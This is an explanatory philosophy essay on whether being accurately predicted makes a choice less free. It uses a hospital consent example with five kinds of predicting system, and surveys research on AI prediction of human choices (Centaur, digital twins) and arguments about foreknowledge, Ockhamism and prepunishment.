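# Does Being Accurately Predicted Make a Person's Choice Less Free?

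## What is being asked when someone asks whether a predicted choice is free?

Philosophers have long asked whether a person can choose freely if somebody already knows what the choice will be. Medieval writers asked this about God, who they believed knew in advance what everyone would do. Ancient writers, and most writers since the rise of modern science, have worried instead about prior causes, according to the entry on free will in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. But a predictor, meaning any person or system that forecasts someone's choice before she makes it, can also be a friend, a doctor or a piece of software. These everyday predictors differ in what they can do about what they foresee. So there are at least two worries: that foresight by itself makes a choice less free, and that how free the choice is depends on whether the predictor could have changed the outcome.

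An example helps keep these apart. A hospital uses its system to ask Ana, a patient, whether a research programme may use her medical records. She reads the description, thinks for a minute about her privacy and her father, who has the illness the researchers study, and presses "yes". She doesn't know whether the system had predicted her answer.

### Five versions of the same yes

Ana's side of the story stays fixed from here on: the same thoughts, the same minute, the same button. Only the system differs.

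In the simplest version, the system is a **witness**. It prompts her for an answer and records it, with no forecast of what she will say and no power over it.

Now add a forecast. The **forecaster** has correctly predicted Ana's yes before the question reaches her screen, perhaps from her earlier answers, but it cannot change the answer. (How often real systems get such forecasts right is a factual matter; for the comparison, take the forecast to be correct.)

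The **able bystander** has the forecast and can also redirect Ana, which means stepping in before she answers and getting her to give the other answer. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) lists three ways of hindering an option: removing it, attaching a penalty that turns it into a different and worse option, and misrepresenting it. The system might hide the "no" button, or warn Ana falsely that refusing will delay her treatment. Suppose that whatever method it has would work. The able bystander would still not have interfered with a refusal.

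The **standby intervener** has the same forecast and the same power, and would have used that power to redirect her to a yes if it had foreseen a refusal. It foresaw a yes, so it did nothing. Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) uses the best-known related case, in which the intervener never needs to act, to argue that a person can be responsible without having been able to do otherwise.

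The **selective asker** has no power over anyone's answer, but it asks only people who it predicts will say yes, or only at moments when it predicts they will. It should be compared with the forecaster, because the two differ only in how they use their predictions. The forecaster asks Ana regardless of its prediction, while the selective asker asks her because it predicts she will agree.

| Version | Forecasts her answer | Could redirect her | Would redirect a refusal | Uses the forecast to decide whom or when to ask | What happens if Ana is heading for a no |
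|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness | No | No | No | No | She refuses |
| Forecaster | Yes | No | No | No | She refuses, as the system expected |
| Able bystander | Yes | Yes | No | No | She refuses, and the system lets it stand |
| Standby intervener | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The system steps in and she says yes |
| Selective asker | Yes | No | No | Yes | She never gets the question, or gets it another day |

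The difference between "could have redirected" and "would have redirected" is easy to miss because neither system does anything to Ana. An engineer who inspected the able bystander and the standby intervener might find the same forecasting software and the same means of interfering, with one setting different. The records of Ana's visit would match too. The outcomes would differ only if Ana had been leaning the other way. She would then have refused with the able bystander, but agreed like everyone else with the standby intervener.

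Pettit also speaks of "standby" control, but he means the mere power to hinder, which is the able bystander's position. In his terms, an agent who *would* hinder an option if the other person selected it is already controlling her actively.

### Four things that "free" can mean

People who call Ana's choice free may mean that she had alternatives, such as saying no. Timpe (2018), in *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will*, calls this the leeway conception and reports that philosophers have given it most of their attention over the last century. In his example, a man drives to work freely only if he could also have freely cycled or skipped work.

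The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free will points out that "could" has to mean more than that something else might have happened. Ana needs some ability to bring the other outcome about. An old proposal is that a person is able to do otherwise if and only if she would do otherwise were she to choose to. Critics answer that this covers acting but not choosing. Their objection has some force in Ana's case. Suppose the standby intervener works by stopping a refusal from ever forming in her mind, and leaves the buttons alone. Then it may still be true that she would answer "no" if she chose "no", even though she could never have chosen it.

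People may also mean that the choice came from Ana. Timpe calls this the sourcehood conception, and in the strong form he states, a choice is free only if nothing outside the person is its ultimate origin. A weaker version requires only that Ana's own reasons caused her, in the right sort of way, to say yes.

This second meaning is close to what philosophers call personal autonomy, or self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) sorts accounts of it into four overlapping families. On coherence accounts, Ana governs herself if the motive behind her yes agrees with her own point of view, for instance with what she wants to be moved by. Reasons-responsive accounts add that the motive, or the process that produced it, must be able to respond to a good range of the reasons for and against. A related family puts more emphasis on Ana's reasoning and requires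 that she be able to examine her motives in light of whatever else she believes and wants, and revise them. Incompatibilist accounts require that no events beyond her control determined her motives. Everyone agrees that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy, but there is much less agreement about why. None of the four families has a condition about what an onlooker knew beforehand, which may be correct or may be an oversight.

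Pettit uses "free" in a social sense, which he distinguishes from free will and from the self-mastery that a weak-willed person lacks. A choice is free in this sense when nobody else has the power to interfere with it. Being subject to such power is domination, and Pettit holds that even a well-meaning master dominates. The idea comes from the republican tradition in political thought, in which liberty means "independence from arbitrary power", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism.

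Lastly, someone who asks whether Ana agreed freely may want to know whether her consent is valid. Valid consent is agreement that makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. Ana's valid consent would allow the researchers to open her file, which would otherwise wrong her. Theorists of consent disagree about what valid consent requires. But unlike the question of whether Ana was the source of her choice, this question is partly about what the researchers are allowed to do.

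Most of the literature on free will developed around questions of praise and blame.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines free will as the control people need over their actions to deserve praise or blame. Nobody blames Ana for agreeing. An argument that a person stays blameworthy in some strange situation may well be sound, but it would take a further step to show that Ana's consent is valid.

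### How a choice can pass one test and fail another

Many philosophers think free will involves both alternatives and sourcehood. In ordinary life, people who have both usually also have no master and give valid consent, but small changes to Ana's story would leave her with some of these four things and not others.

Suppose a programming slip has left the "no" button dead, and Ana presses "yes" without ever trying it. She acted on her own reasons. She could not have refused, at least on that form. Yet nobody had power over her, since the fault was an accident. (Pettit would say that a choice with an option outside her capacity is not even a candidate for social freedom. That is a different complaint from domination.)

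If the button worked but Ana's upbringing had left her unable to question anything a doctor wants, both options would be open and nobody would be ready to interfere. On the accounts that stress reasoning, though, the people who indoctrinated her would govern this choice more than she would.

The form might instead omit, because of a clerical error, that a foreign company will store the records. Ana would still have had alternatives, followed her own reasons and answered to no one, but many people would doubt that she consented to the foreign storage.

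Two people could therefore argue about whether Ana was "free" when one means that she could have refused and the other means that no one had power over her. Timpe warns against such merely verbal disputes.

### Determinism, predictability and control

Worries about prediction tend to borrow their force from two neighbouring ideas, determinism and control.

Determinism is a thesis about the world: the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Predictability depends on the predictor as well. A choice is predictable for someone who can reliably form a correct forecast of it in advance, and it may be quite unpredictable for someone else. Control, in the sense that matters between Ana and the system, is a relation between two parties. On Pettit's definition, one agent controls another's choice to the extent that the first can hinder one of the options at will. (Writers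 on free will also use "control" for a person's grip on her own conduct, which is nearly the opposite thing.)

For predictors with finite powers, determinism and predictability are "simply not logically connected at all", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*. Prominent thinkers have nonetheless confused the two. In 1820, Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could do the calculations; nothing would be uncertain to it. Karl Popper later defined determinism in terms of predictability.

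A process can be determined and still be unpredictable, as a simple arithmetic example shows. The process starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops any whole-number part, and repeats. Each number completely determines the next. But any error in the starting number also doubles at each step, so a predictor who knows the start to within one part in a million can no longer tell what the number is after about twenty steps. Mathematicians call this sensitivity to starting conditions chaos, and many physical systems have it.

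An old friend who would have bet on Ana's yes is an example of prediction without control. In *A System of Logic*, Mill observed that we do not feel less free because people who know us well are sure how we will act, and that we sometimes resent their doubts as a slur on our character. Mill thought that causes settle human conduct, but his observation does not depend on that, since the friend could be right about Ana nearly every time even in a world with some real chance in it. However, the observation is about how free we feel, and we can be mistaken about whether we are free.

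Pettit gives an example of control without prediction. All the doors in front of a person are open, but a doorkeeper can shut any of them at his discretion, even if he has no idea which one she will try.

The standby intervener has both the doorkeeper's power and the friend's foresight. A doorkeeper without foresight who wanted to guarantee a result would have to shut doors in advance or drag people back afterwards. Someone who can foresee the result may be able to guarantee it without intervening on most days.

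### Where determinism enters the comparison

Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. They think coercion, brainwashing and irresistible urges take freedom away, but ordinary causation does not. Incompatibilists hold that determinism rules out free will. They argue that Ana could act freely in a determined world only if she controlled the laws of nature or what happened before her birth, which nobody does.

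Timpe shows that this dispute is independent of the one about alternatives and sources. Peter van Inwagen is an incompatibilist because he thinks freedom requires the ability to do otherwise, but David Lewis thought a person could have that ability in a determined world. Robert Kane and Derk Pereboom are incompatibilists who emphasize where an action comes from.

If determinism is true, it is true in all five versions of Ana's case, so it cannot explain why her yes would be less free in one version than in another. An incompatibilist who accepts determinism will say that Ana lacks free will in every version, but can still ask whether she was under someone's power and whether the researchers may open her file.

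With the witness, the question is what makes an ordinary yes free. With the forecaster, it is whether Ana loses anything because the system predicted her answer. The able bystander could have stopped her from refusing but would not have. Is that enough for her yes to be free? The standby intervener would have accepted only a yes, which Ana gave for her own reasons. Was the answer still hers to give? With the selective asker, no one was ready to change her answer, but she would not have been asked if she had been going to say no. How much is her yes worth in that case?

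## How accurately can a person's choice be predicted?

In Ana's story, the forecaster is assumed to be right about her. How accurate a real predictor could be depends partly on physics and partly on how consistently people behave. Today's machines are far less accurate than physics allows.

### Laplace's demon and the speed of light

For Laplace's imagined intelligence, which later writers called his demon, "the future just like the past would be present before its eyes".

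In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias deny that determinism implies that a predictor with enough information could have worked out Ana's yes before she was born. They are responding to an argument against compatibilism. In Alfred Mele's version, a goddess called Diana puts together a fertilised egg so that the man who grows from it will decide, thirty years later, to steal a wallet. According to the argument, this man is not free, and an ordinary person in a deterministic world is no different. But Diana's plan works only if she can foresee with certainty what each possible egg would lead to. Deery and Nahmias reply that she could not do this in a universe with our physical laws, even a deterministic one.

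The argument starts from relativity. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, so an event can only be affected by things close enough for their influence to arrive in time. Physicists call the set of all such earlier events the event's backward light cone, because the region it covers gets wider the further back one goes. A predictor's own backward light cone contains everything she could have heard about when she makes her forecast. To be certain of a later event, she would have to know about everything that might affect it, but the later event's cone includes events outside hers. If she makes her forecast ten seconds ahead, something happening at that moment three million kilometres away can still affect the outcome, and no news of it can have reached her.

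Deery and Nahmias illustrate this with a row of 5,000 dominoes that takes 500 seconds to fall. The last domino is supposed to hit a switch that lights a "Happy New Year" sign at midnight. As the first one topples, a solar flare leaves the sun. Its radiation reaches the Earth 500 seconds later and disables the switch, so the sign stays dark. Nothing in this story is random, yet nobody standing by the first domino could have known about the flare, because no signal could have reached them before the radiation did.

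A prediction made thirty years ahead has to account for events up to thirty light years away. Suppose a civilisation at that distance sends a message just as Diana finishes her work. The message arrives shortly before the planned theft, and the man stays home to watch the news about aliens instead of stealing.

Deery and Nahmias add that such a distant event does not yet exist for Diana, rather than merely being unknown to her, because relativity gives no objective answer to whether it has "already" happened. This claim is more contentious, and the argument doesn't seem to need it, because a predictor cannot use information she cannot get, whatever the right metaphysics of time may be.

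The argument rules out certainty, but not a predictor who is right 999 times in a thousand, and the forecaster in Ana's story only has to be correct, not infallible. Deery and Nahmias also make an exception for events that a predictor could shield from all outside influence, though they think this is impossible for human affairs over any extended period. They concede that Diana might succeed with some near-future forecasts, because the Earth is a relatively closed system. Ana thinks for one minute, and light crosses the Earth in less than a twentieth of a second, so a well-placed predictor could have information about nearly everything that might sway her in that minute. It could still fail to foresee radiation from space, but it is hard to see why that would change her mind about her medical records.

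The standby intervener has an even easier task. Deery and Nahmias say that the light-cone limit does not rule out a manipulator who stays "online", watching events and stepping in when they depart from the plan. Such a manipulator could make up for poor long-range forecasts by monitoring Ana's face or brain until the last moment.

The limit also applies only to predictors who learn about the world through physical signals. Someone might place Diana outside the universe, where believers have often placed God. Deery and Nahmias reply that this assumes a good deal beyond determinism. A defender would have to explain how an outsider could learn the complete state of the universe and then act on the universe. Explaining the action resembles the problem Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia raised for Descartes, about how an immaterial mind could move a body. However, a being that only foresees doesn't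 need to act on the universe, so their argument leaves the old worry about divine foreknowledge largely intact.

### What Centaur's 64% measures

Practical problems limit real predictors long before the speed of light does. One of the most ambitious predictors is Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues adapted from Meta's Llama 3.1. They described it in *Centaur* (2024), later published in *Nature* as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They wrote out the records of 160 psychology experiments as text. More than 60,000 participants had made over ten million choices in these experiments, some of which involved choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payouts. The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. It used a participant's earlier choices in the same experiment to assign a probability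 to each possible next choice.

Centaur's score depends on how much probability it assigned to the choices people actually made. Its negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, averaged 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialised models from psychology and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Converted to probabilities, Centaur typically assigned about 0.64 to the participant's actual choice and the specialised models about 0.57 (both geometric means), which is a clear improvement but still far from certainty.

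The press has also reported a figure of 64%, but the match is a coincidence because it comes from another test. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* presents it as Centaur's top accuracy across a series of psychological experiments. In the paper by Binz and colleagues, it comes from one study in which participants had to guess other players' responses in four economic games. Centaur, taking the part of a participant, guessed correctly 64% of the time when the other players were human and 35% of the time when they were artificial agents with matching statistics. The 64% therefore measures how well Centaur guessed human players' moves in those games, not the share of all human choices it predicts correctly.

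Critics have also questioned how Centaur gets its results. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur beat the specialised models even without the task description, but underperformed in other tasks without the record of earlier choices. Its authors argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from regularities in the sequence of a person's choices. In a related test described by Live Science, Wei Liu and Nai Ding changed multiple-choice questions from Centaur's training so that the instruction read "Please choose option A", and Centaur kept giving the answers that had been correct before the change. Their test covered only four tasks, though, and did not address Centaur's success with participants it had never seen. Centaur's authors had not replied to Live Science's questions when the article came out. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*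 (2026) raises theoretical concerns about treating Centaur's success at prediction as a sign that it works like a human mind.

Extrapolating from Ana's habits can still produce a correct prediction, which is enough for someone who only wants a forecast. But this shortcut requires a series of similar choices, and the hospital asks Ana about her records only once.

### Digital twins of real people

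Other researchers give a language model a long record of what one real person has said, then ask it to answer new questions as she would. They call the result a digital twin.

For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans for about two and a half hours each, on topics including personality and attitudes to risk. They held back the answers to 88 questions, taken from classic experiments on judgement and a study of what people would buy at various prices, and had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, predict them. The participants answered the same 88 questions again a few weeks later, which showed how often they gave the same answer twice.

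Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, with questions such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a certain job. The researchers compared the full twins with twins given only 14 demographic facts and with a model given no personal information.

The strongest twins so far come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, who also filled in surveys. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

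Ana's choice is a yes or no. The study most similar in form is *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026), which used a model to predict whether each of 30 Twin-2K-500 participants would say they would buy each of 20 products. Given the full survey record, the model was right 56% to 57% of the time. It did better when the researchers picked out a few relevant answers and gave it rules for using them.

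| Study | What counts as correct | With rich personal data | Comparison | Same people asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toubia and colleagues | Partial credit for near misses | 71.7% | 59.2% (random guessing) | 81.7% |
| Peng and colleagues | Partial credit for near misses | 74.8% | 73.4% (no personal information) | – |
| Park and colleagues | Exact match | 72.8% | 59.3% (everyone's commonest answer) | 79.5% |
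| Deng and colleagues | Exact yes or no | 62–63% | 50% (a coin toss) | 85.0% |

The percentages in different rows are not comparable, because near misses can earn generous partial credit. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 83%, so even random guessing gets 59% in the first row. Toubia and colleagues stress that their twins reached about 87.7% of the accuracy with which people repeat their own answers. The twins closed only about 56% of the gap between random guessing and that accuracy.

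Peng and colleagues got weaker results. Giving a model hundreds of a person's answers improved its predictions by 1.4 points over a model given no information about her, and the gain over a model given only the 14 demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance. The full twins were somewhat better at predicting who would answer higher than whom, but the correlation was still only about 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

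Park and colleagues did much better. Using demographic facts, they predicted 60.4% of answers correctly, barely more than by always guessing the most common answer. Using interviews and surveys together, they closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the consistency of participants' own answers. It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the newer model, the interviews or the choice of questions. For about one question in ten, participants had stated the answer outright in the interview, even though the researchers had removed questions that overlapped with it.

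A predictor may not need a special interview, either. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026, *Synthetic Personalities*) built digital twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey, chosen because it resembles data that companies already hold. Their best version scored 78.8% with partial credit, with a correlation of up to 0.59. A hospital that had known Ana for years might have similar data.

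### People do not always agree with themselves

Researchers usually treat a person's own consistency as the ceiling for predicting her. It seems unreasonable to expect a machine to match Ana's answers more often than she repeats them herself. Toubia and colleagues report an accuracy of 71.7%, which is 87.7% of the ceiling, so the ceiling is just under 82% (71.7 divided by 0.877).

A predictor could match a person's survey answers more often than the person repeats them. People sometimes really change their minds between two surveys, so the repeat rate is only a lower bound on how reliably they answer, as *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) points out.

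A predictor can be right about a person's answers more often than those answers agree with each other. Suppose Ana would say yes to a question on nine occasions out of ten, with nothing to distinguish the tenth. The chance that two of her answers agree is the chance of two yeses (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) plus the chance of two noes (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), or 82%. A predictor that says "yes" every time, without telling her, is right 90% of the time, and it needs only the information that she usually says yes. Doing better than 90% would require information about what makes the tenth occasion different, and in this example there is none.

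### Being right on average and being right about Ana

If the hospital asks 1,000 patients for their records and 900 agree, a system that predicts a yes from everybody is right 90% of the time. But it is wrong about all 100 patients who refuse, and its prediction for Ana isn't based on any information about her.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) find something similar in much more sophisticated systems. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, they report that LLM digital twins can reproduce the average results of experiments while providing little information about which individuals differ from the average. They point out that randomly shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would leave the averages unchanged.

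Accuracy about one person therefore has to be measured separately, by comparing many predictions with many of her answers. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) measures both how well twins track the differences between people on a given question and how well each twin reproduces one individual's pattern of answers. Unusual people are especially hard to predict. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had several older models use a person's social-media posts to fill in a personality questionnaire. The models did best with people near the middle of each scale. They often placed people at the extremes close to the middle too, which a low average error can hide.

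Even if the system has predicted Ana's answers well, that would not settle how likely it is to be right about this choice. If it has been right about 85% of her answers, most of those may have been easy to predict, and the question about her records may be harder. She makes this choice only once, and one right or wrong prediction can't show whether the system's stated probability was accurate. That has to be checked across comparable cases. If the system is well calibrated, as statisticians call it, the predictions it gave a 95% chance of being right will have been right about 95% of the time.

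Language models can give a confidence level for each answer. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a language model acting as a person's digital twin answered survey questions for them only when its confidence was above 75%. It answered 51.1% of the questions and left the rest to the person. But this confidence is only the probability the model assigns to its own answer, and we can tell whether it is reliable only by comparing the model's answers with what people actually choose. There may be little to compare for momentous choices, such as whether to have a serious operation, because most people make them a few times in their lives at most.

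Predictability may also depend on the stakes. Park and colleagues had their participants play five economic games for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with the richest data missed the players' choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28, and the players' own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. Two-hour interviews and surveys helped the model predict people's answers about politics or religion, but did not help it predict their choices with money.

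None of these studies tested whether a machine can predict consent that has real consequences, such as agreeing to an operation or letting researchers open a medical file. The closest was a hypothetical question in the study by Toubia and colleagues. Participants imagined a flu that kills 10% of those it affects, and a vaccine that prevents it but carries a 5% risk of death. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did, so at least nine in ten of the people who refused had a twin that accepted. Toubia and colleagues suggest checking whether twins trust the medical profession more than people do. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model from 2025, and a newer one might do better. But a hospital system with the same bias would correctly predict the choices of most patients who agree, as Ana does, and very few of those who refuse.

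## Does the fact that a choice was foreseen make it unavoidable?

Suppose the hospital's forecaster stores the forecast "yes" for Ana at nine o'clock, and she presses "yes" at five past. By then nobody can change the forecast, because it is in the past. Some philosophers think that a past fact of this kind can leave a person with no choice. Their best argument concerns a predictor who cannot be wrong, so it makes sense to test the argument on that case first and then see how much of it applies to a machine.

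### Pike's argument

The modern version comes from Pike (1965), in *Divine Omniscience and Voluntary Action*. His example is a man called Jones, who mows his lawn one Saturday. Plantinga (1986), in *On Ockham's Way Out*, analyses the argument in detail. In outline, it runs like this:

1. Eighty years before that Saturday, God believed that Jones would mow his lawn on it.
2. God cannot believe anything false.
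3. So if Jones was able to leave the lawn alone, he was able to do one of three things: make God's belief false, bring it about that God had never held it, or bring it about that God had not existed at the time.
4. Nobody is able to do any of these things.
5. So Jones was not able to leave the lawn alone.
6. A person who is not able to refrain from an act does not do it freely.
7. So Jones did not mow freely.

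The argument is that the past belief is fixed and entails the mowing, so the mowing is fixed too. This doesn't depend on a particular religion, since the argument applies to any being with infallible beliefs about the future.

One way to resist is to deny step 1. Some philosophers, following Aristotle, hold that there is no truth yet about what a person will freely do, which leaves God nothing to believe. Boethius placed God outside time, so that God did not believe anything "eighty years ago". Peter van Inwagen answers that a timeless God could still put a stone slab into the world with an inscription stating what van Inwagen will do on a certain morning in 2034. The slab would then be as much a part of the past as any belief. (Luis de Molina's theory that God knows what each person would freely do in every possible circumstance might explain how God foresees the mowing, but it doesn't by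 itself refute any of the steps.)

Another response is to deny step 6. Augustine held that God's foreknowledge does not force anything to happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004), David Hunt builds on this. Hunt says that if the argument succeeds as far as step 5, it describes a man who cannot do otherwise but who acts entirely on his own, since God's belief plays no part in explaining why he mows. That man looks free, so step 6 must be false. Anyone who thinks freedom requires real alternatives will reject this and want to find the mistake in an earlier step.

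### Two meanings of "must"

An older argument for the same conclusion contains a simple mistake. In a dialogue by Augustine, Evodius reasons that whatever God foreknows must happen, and asks how the will can then be free. Aquinas saw that this "must" is ambiguous. If someone sees Socrates sitting, then Socrates must be sitting, but it doesn't follow that he was unable to stand.

Let F mean that somebody foresaw Ana's yes, let Y mean that she says yes, and read □ as "necessarily". There are two claims to keep apart:

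- □(F → Y): necessarily, if somebody foresaw her yes, she says yes.
- F → □Y: if somebody foresaw her yes, she says yes necessarily.

If a choice is foreseen, it must happen, because a mistaken forecast doesn't count as foreseeing. Evodius needs the further claim that the choice itself is unavoidable, and Plantinga sees no reason at all to believe it. If a friend has correctly guessed tomorrow's lottery numbers, those numbers must come up, since otherwise the guess wouldn't be correct, but the guess doesn't affect the draw.

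According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will*, the whole conflict rests on an error of this kind and disappears once the error is corrected. That seems right about Evodius's argument, but it doesn't seem enough to answer Pike's. □Y does follow from □(F → Y) if □F is also true, and Pike has a reason to treat F as necessary in a special sense, because F is in the past and no one can change it now.

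### Ockham's reply

Suppose a woman visits Paris in May and never goes back. It is then a fact about May that she visited Paris for the last time, but this fact depends partly on what she does afterwards. Until she dies, she could make it false by returning to Paris, without changing anything that happened in May.

William of Ockham noticed in the fourteenth century that some statements are about the past only in their wording. Philosophers now call the facts they express soft, and facts strictly about the past hard. On Ockham's view, only hard facts are beyond our control. Plantinga argues that God's belief that Jones will mow on Saturday is soft. Since God cannot be wrong, the belief entails that Jones mows, so it is partly a fact about Saturday. Jones could have left the lawn alone, and if he had, God would have believed something different all along, so the past would not have changed.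 Finch (2015), in *Ockhamism*, explains that Ockhamists distinguish changing the past from having a choice about what the past was like.

But a belief somebody held eighty years ago seems as firmly in the past as an explosion last week. John Martin Fischer objects that, for the belief to be soft, the same state of God's mind would have to count as one belief if Jones mows and as another, or none, if he doesn't. Todd (2013), in *Prepunishment and Explanatory Dependence*, adds a harder case, in which God foresees a person's act and punishes him for it in advance. The punishment depends on the later act just as the belief does, yet once the person has been punished, it is hard to believe that he can still avoid the act.

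Some defenders reply that only the part of the past that doesn't depend on our later choices is fixed, and they appeal to stories about time travel. In one story, a bank's alarm sends its signal back in time, so the police are on their way before the teller presses the button. It seems she can still decide not to press it only if the alarm has malfunctioned. An infallible God cannot be wrong, so Jones seems less able to choose otherwise than the teller.

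### When the predictor can be wrong

The hospital's forecast is clearly a hard fact. A file has contained the word "yes" since nine o'clock, and would have contained it even if Ana had later refused. Ockham's reply therefore doesn't help here, but it isn't needed, because the file does not entail anything about what Ana does.

Because of this, Pike's argument fails at step 4. If Ana was able to refuse, she was able to make the forecast false. No one can prove God wrong, but people often prove machines wrong, as the digital twins' many errors show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the more familiar example of someone who knew from good evidence when classes would begin at her university, though events could have proved her wrong.

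A perfect record wouldn't restore the argument, which depends on a predictor that *cannot* make a mistake. Being right a million times out of a million shows only that a machine has not made one.

Such a record would still need an explanation. Pundik (2019), in *Can Self-Determined Actions Be Predictable?*, argues that sound predictions about people rely on a causal connection, which may run directly from the known fact to the predicted one or through a common cause. People who drink Coca-Cola may be likelier to get skin cancer, he suggests, because living in a hot country leads to both. Ana's case is similar. Her father's illness and her trust in doctors influenced the earlier answers from which the system made its forecast, and they influence her decision now. The forecast has no influence on her, since she doesn't know about it. If an engineer had deleted the file at one minute past nine,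 she would still have pressed "yes". (Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already put money in a box or left it empty according to its forecast, can rely on the same kind of connection.)

Any threat to Ana's freedom therefore has to come from the causes behind the forecast. If those causes determine her yes, incompatibilists will say that she isn't free, but they will say the same when the witness asks her. If the causes only make a yes likely, most libertarians (incompatibilists who believe that people do have free will) won't object, because they accept that free acts have probabilities. Todd (2022), in *Foreknowledge requires determinism*, reaches a similar conclusion even about an infallible God. He argues that the person is most plausibly made unfree by the deterministic causes that infallible foreknowledge would require, not by the foreknowledge itself. Fischer and Ryan Wasserman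 reply that a constraint on freedom need not be a cause. If freedom is the ability to add to the past as it actually was, an infallible past belief could be enough to remove it. That reply doesn't apply to the hospital's system, because Ana can refuse without changing the stored forecast.

A successful forecast can still be evidence that a person isn't choosing freely. If a system could predict a gambler's every bet from signs of addiction, its success would be a reason to doubt that he was betting freely. But any loss of freedom would come from the addiction, and would remain if nobody predicted his bets.

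### Could anyone predict a free choice?

Some libertarians would treat reliable prediction as a sign that Ana's choice was unfree too. Pundik's version of this view starts from Robert Lockie's theory that a free act is determined by the person as a whole.

Since predictions need a causal generalisation, Pundik asks what the cause could be. Lockie rules out character traits, because he denies that any part of a person makes her choices. He also denies that reasons are causes; a person takes them into account and then decides. A probability that existed independently of her would only interfere with her choice, like noise on a telephone line. The only remaining candidate is the person herself, but each person is unique on this theory, and no law makes one person decide as another would. Observing other people therefore gives a predictor no basis for a forecast about her. Pundik allows only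 one exception, for predictions based on the person's own earlier free acts.

If Pundik is right, it matters how the hospital's system made its forecast. If it used only choices that Ana had freely made before, the forecast gives no reason to doubt that her yes was free. But if it can reliably predict her from the behaviour of similar patients, her yes was not free. Pundik thinks his view has the advantage of explaining why common-law courts are so hostile to predictive evidence when they decide whether someone is guilty.

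This view also has a considerable drawback, because it has the odd implication that people lack freedom when they refuse to do something because it is so obviously wrong. Pundik discusses Daniel Dennett's example of a man who is unable to torture an innocent person for $10. A lecturer who meets 150 new students can predict that none of them would do it either, although she knows almost nothing about them. Consistent with his view, Pundik accepts that a refusal determined in this way is unfree, and he doubts that it deserves praise.

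List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that people are often predictable because they choose for reasons that others can understand. He doesn't like alcoholic drinks, for example, so his friends can predict that he will order something else at a restaurant. He still faces a choice each time, and the choice is up to him.

Pundik could accept this example, since the friends may be relying on what List has ordered before. The 150 students are a better test, and List's explanation seems to fit them too, because they all have overwhelming reasons not to torture anyone and $10 is a weak reason to do it. The disagreement is about whether reasons can be causes. List requires a free person's beliefs, desires and intentions to make the difference to what she does, so someone who knows them knows something about what will cause her act. On Lockie's theory, knowing her reasons would not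 be enough to know that.

List argues that Ana could have refused even in a deterministic world, because a description of her as someone with beliefs and aims leaves several next steps open, even if a complete description of her atoms leaves only one. Many libertarians will answer that what her atoms do determines whether she could have refused. But that dispute is about determinism, and it would be the same if nobody had made a forecast.

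### Why not punish a crime in advance?

Smilansky's *Determinism and prepunishment* (2007) challenges compatibilists, who think a choice can be both predictable and free, to explain why we should wait for a crime before punishing it. Suppose that determinism is true and the police know for certain that Smith will commit a crime next week. Compatibilists believe that Smith will commit it freely and will deserve to be punished. Ordinary morality requires us to wait, out of respect for Smith, who might change his mind at the last moment. But the police know that he won't. Smilansky concludes that compatibilists have no principled objection to punishing Smith now, and that their view is therefore much more radical than it looks.

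Beebee (2008), in *Smilansky's Alleged Refutation of Compatibilism*, replies that the problem comes from perfect prediction, not determinism. In Beebee's example, Smith has libertarian free will and the police have a time machine. They travel forward, watch him commit the crime, and return to punish him before he commits it. He could still decide against it, in whatever sense libertarians require, but the police know that he won't. Libertarians therefore face the same question about prepunishment. This seems to answer Smilansky's charge that compatibilism has a special problem, though it doesn't explain what is wrong with prepunishment.

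Beebee also doubts that common sense clearly forbids punishing someone before the crime. Conspiracy to murder is a crime, and Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 made it a crime to prepare an act of terrorism. She suggests that the public accepts such laws because they prevent the later crime. This argument is less convincing, because conspirators have at least done something already, while Smith may not even have thought of his crime yet.

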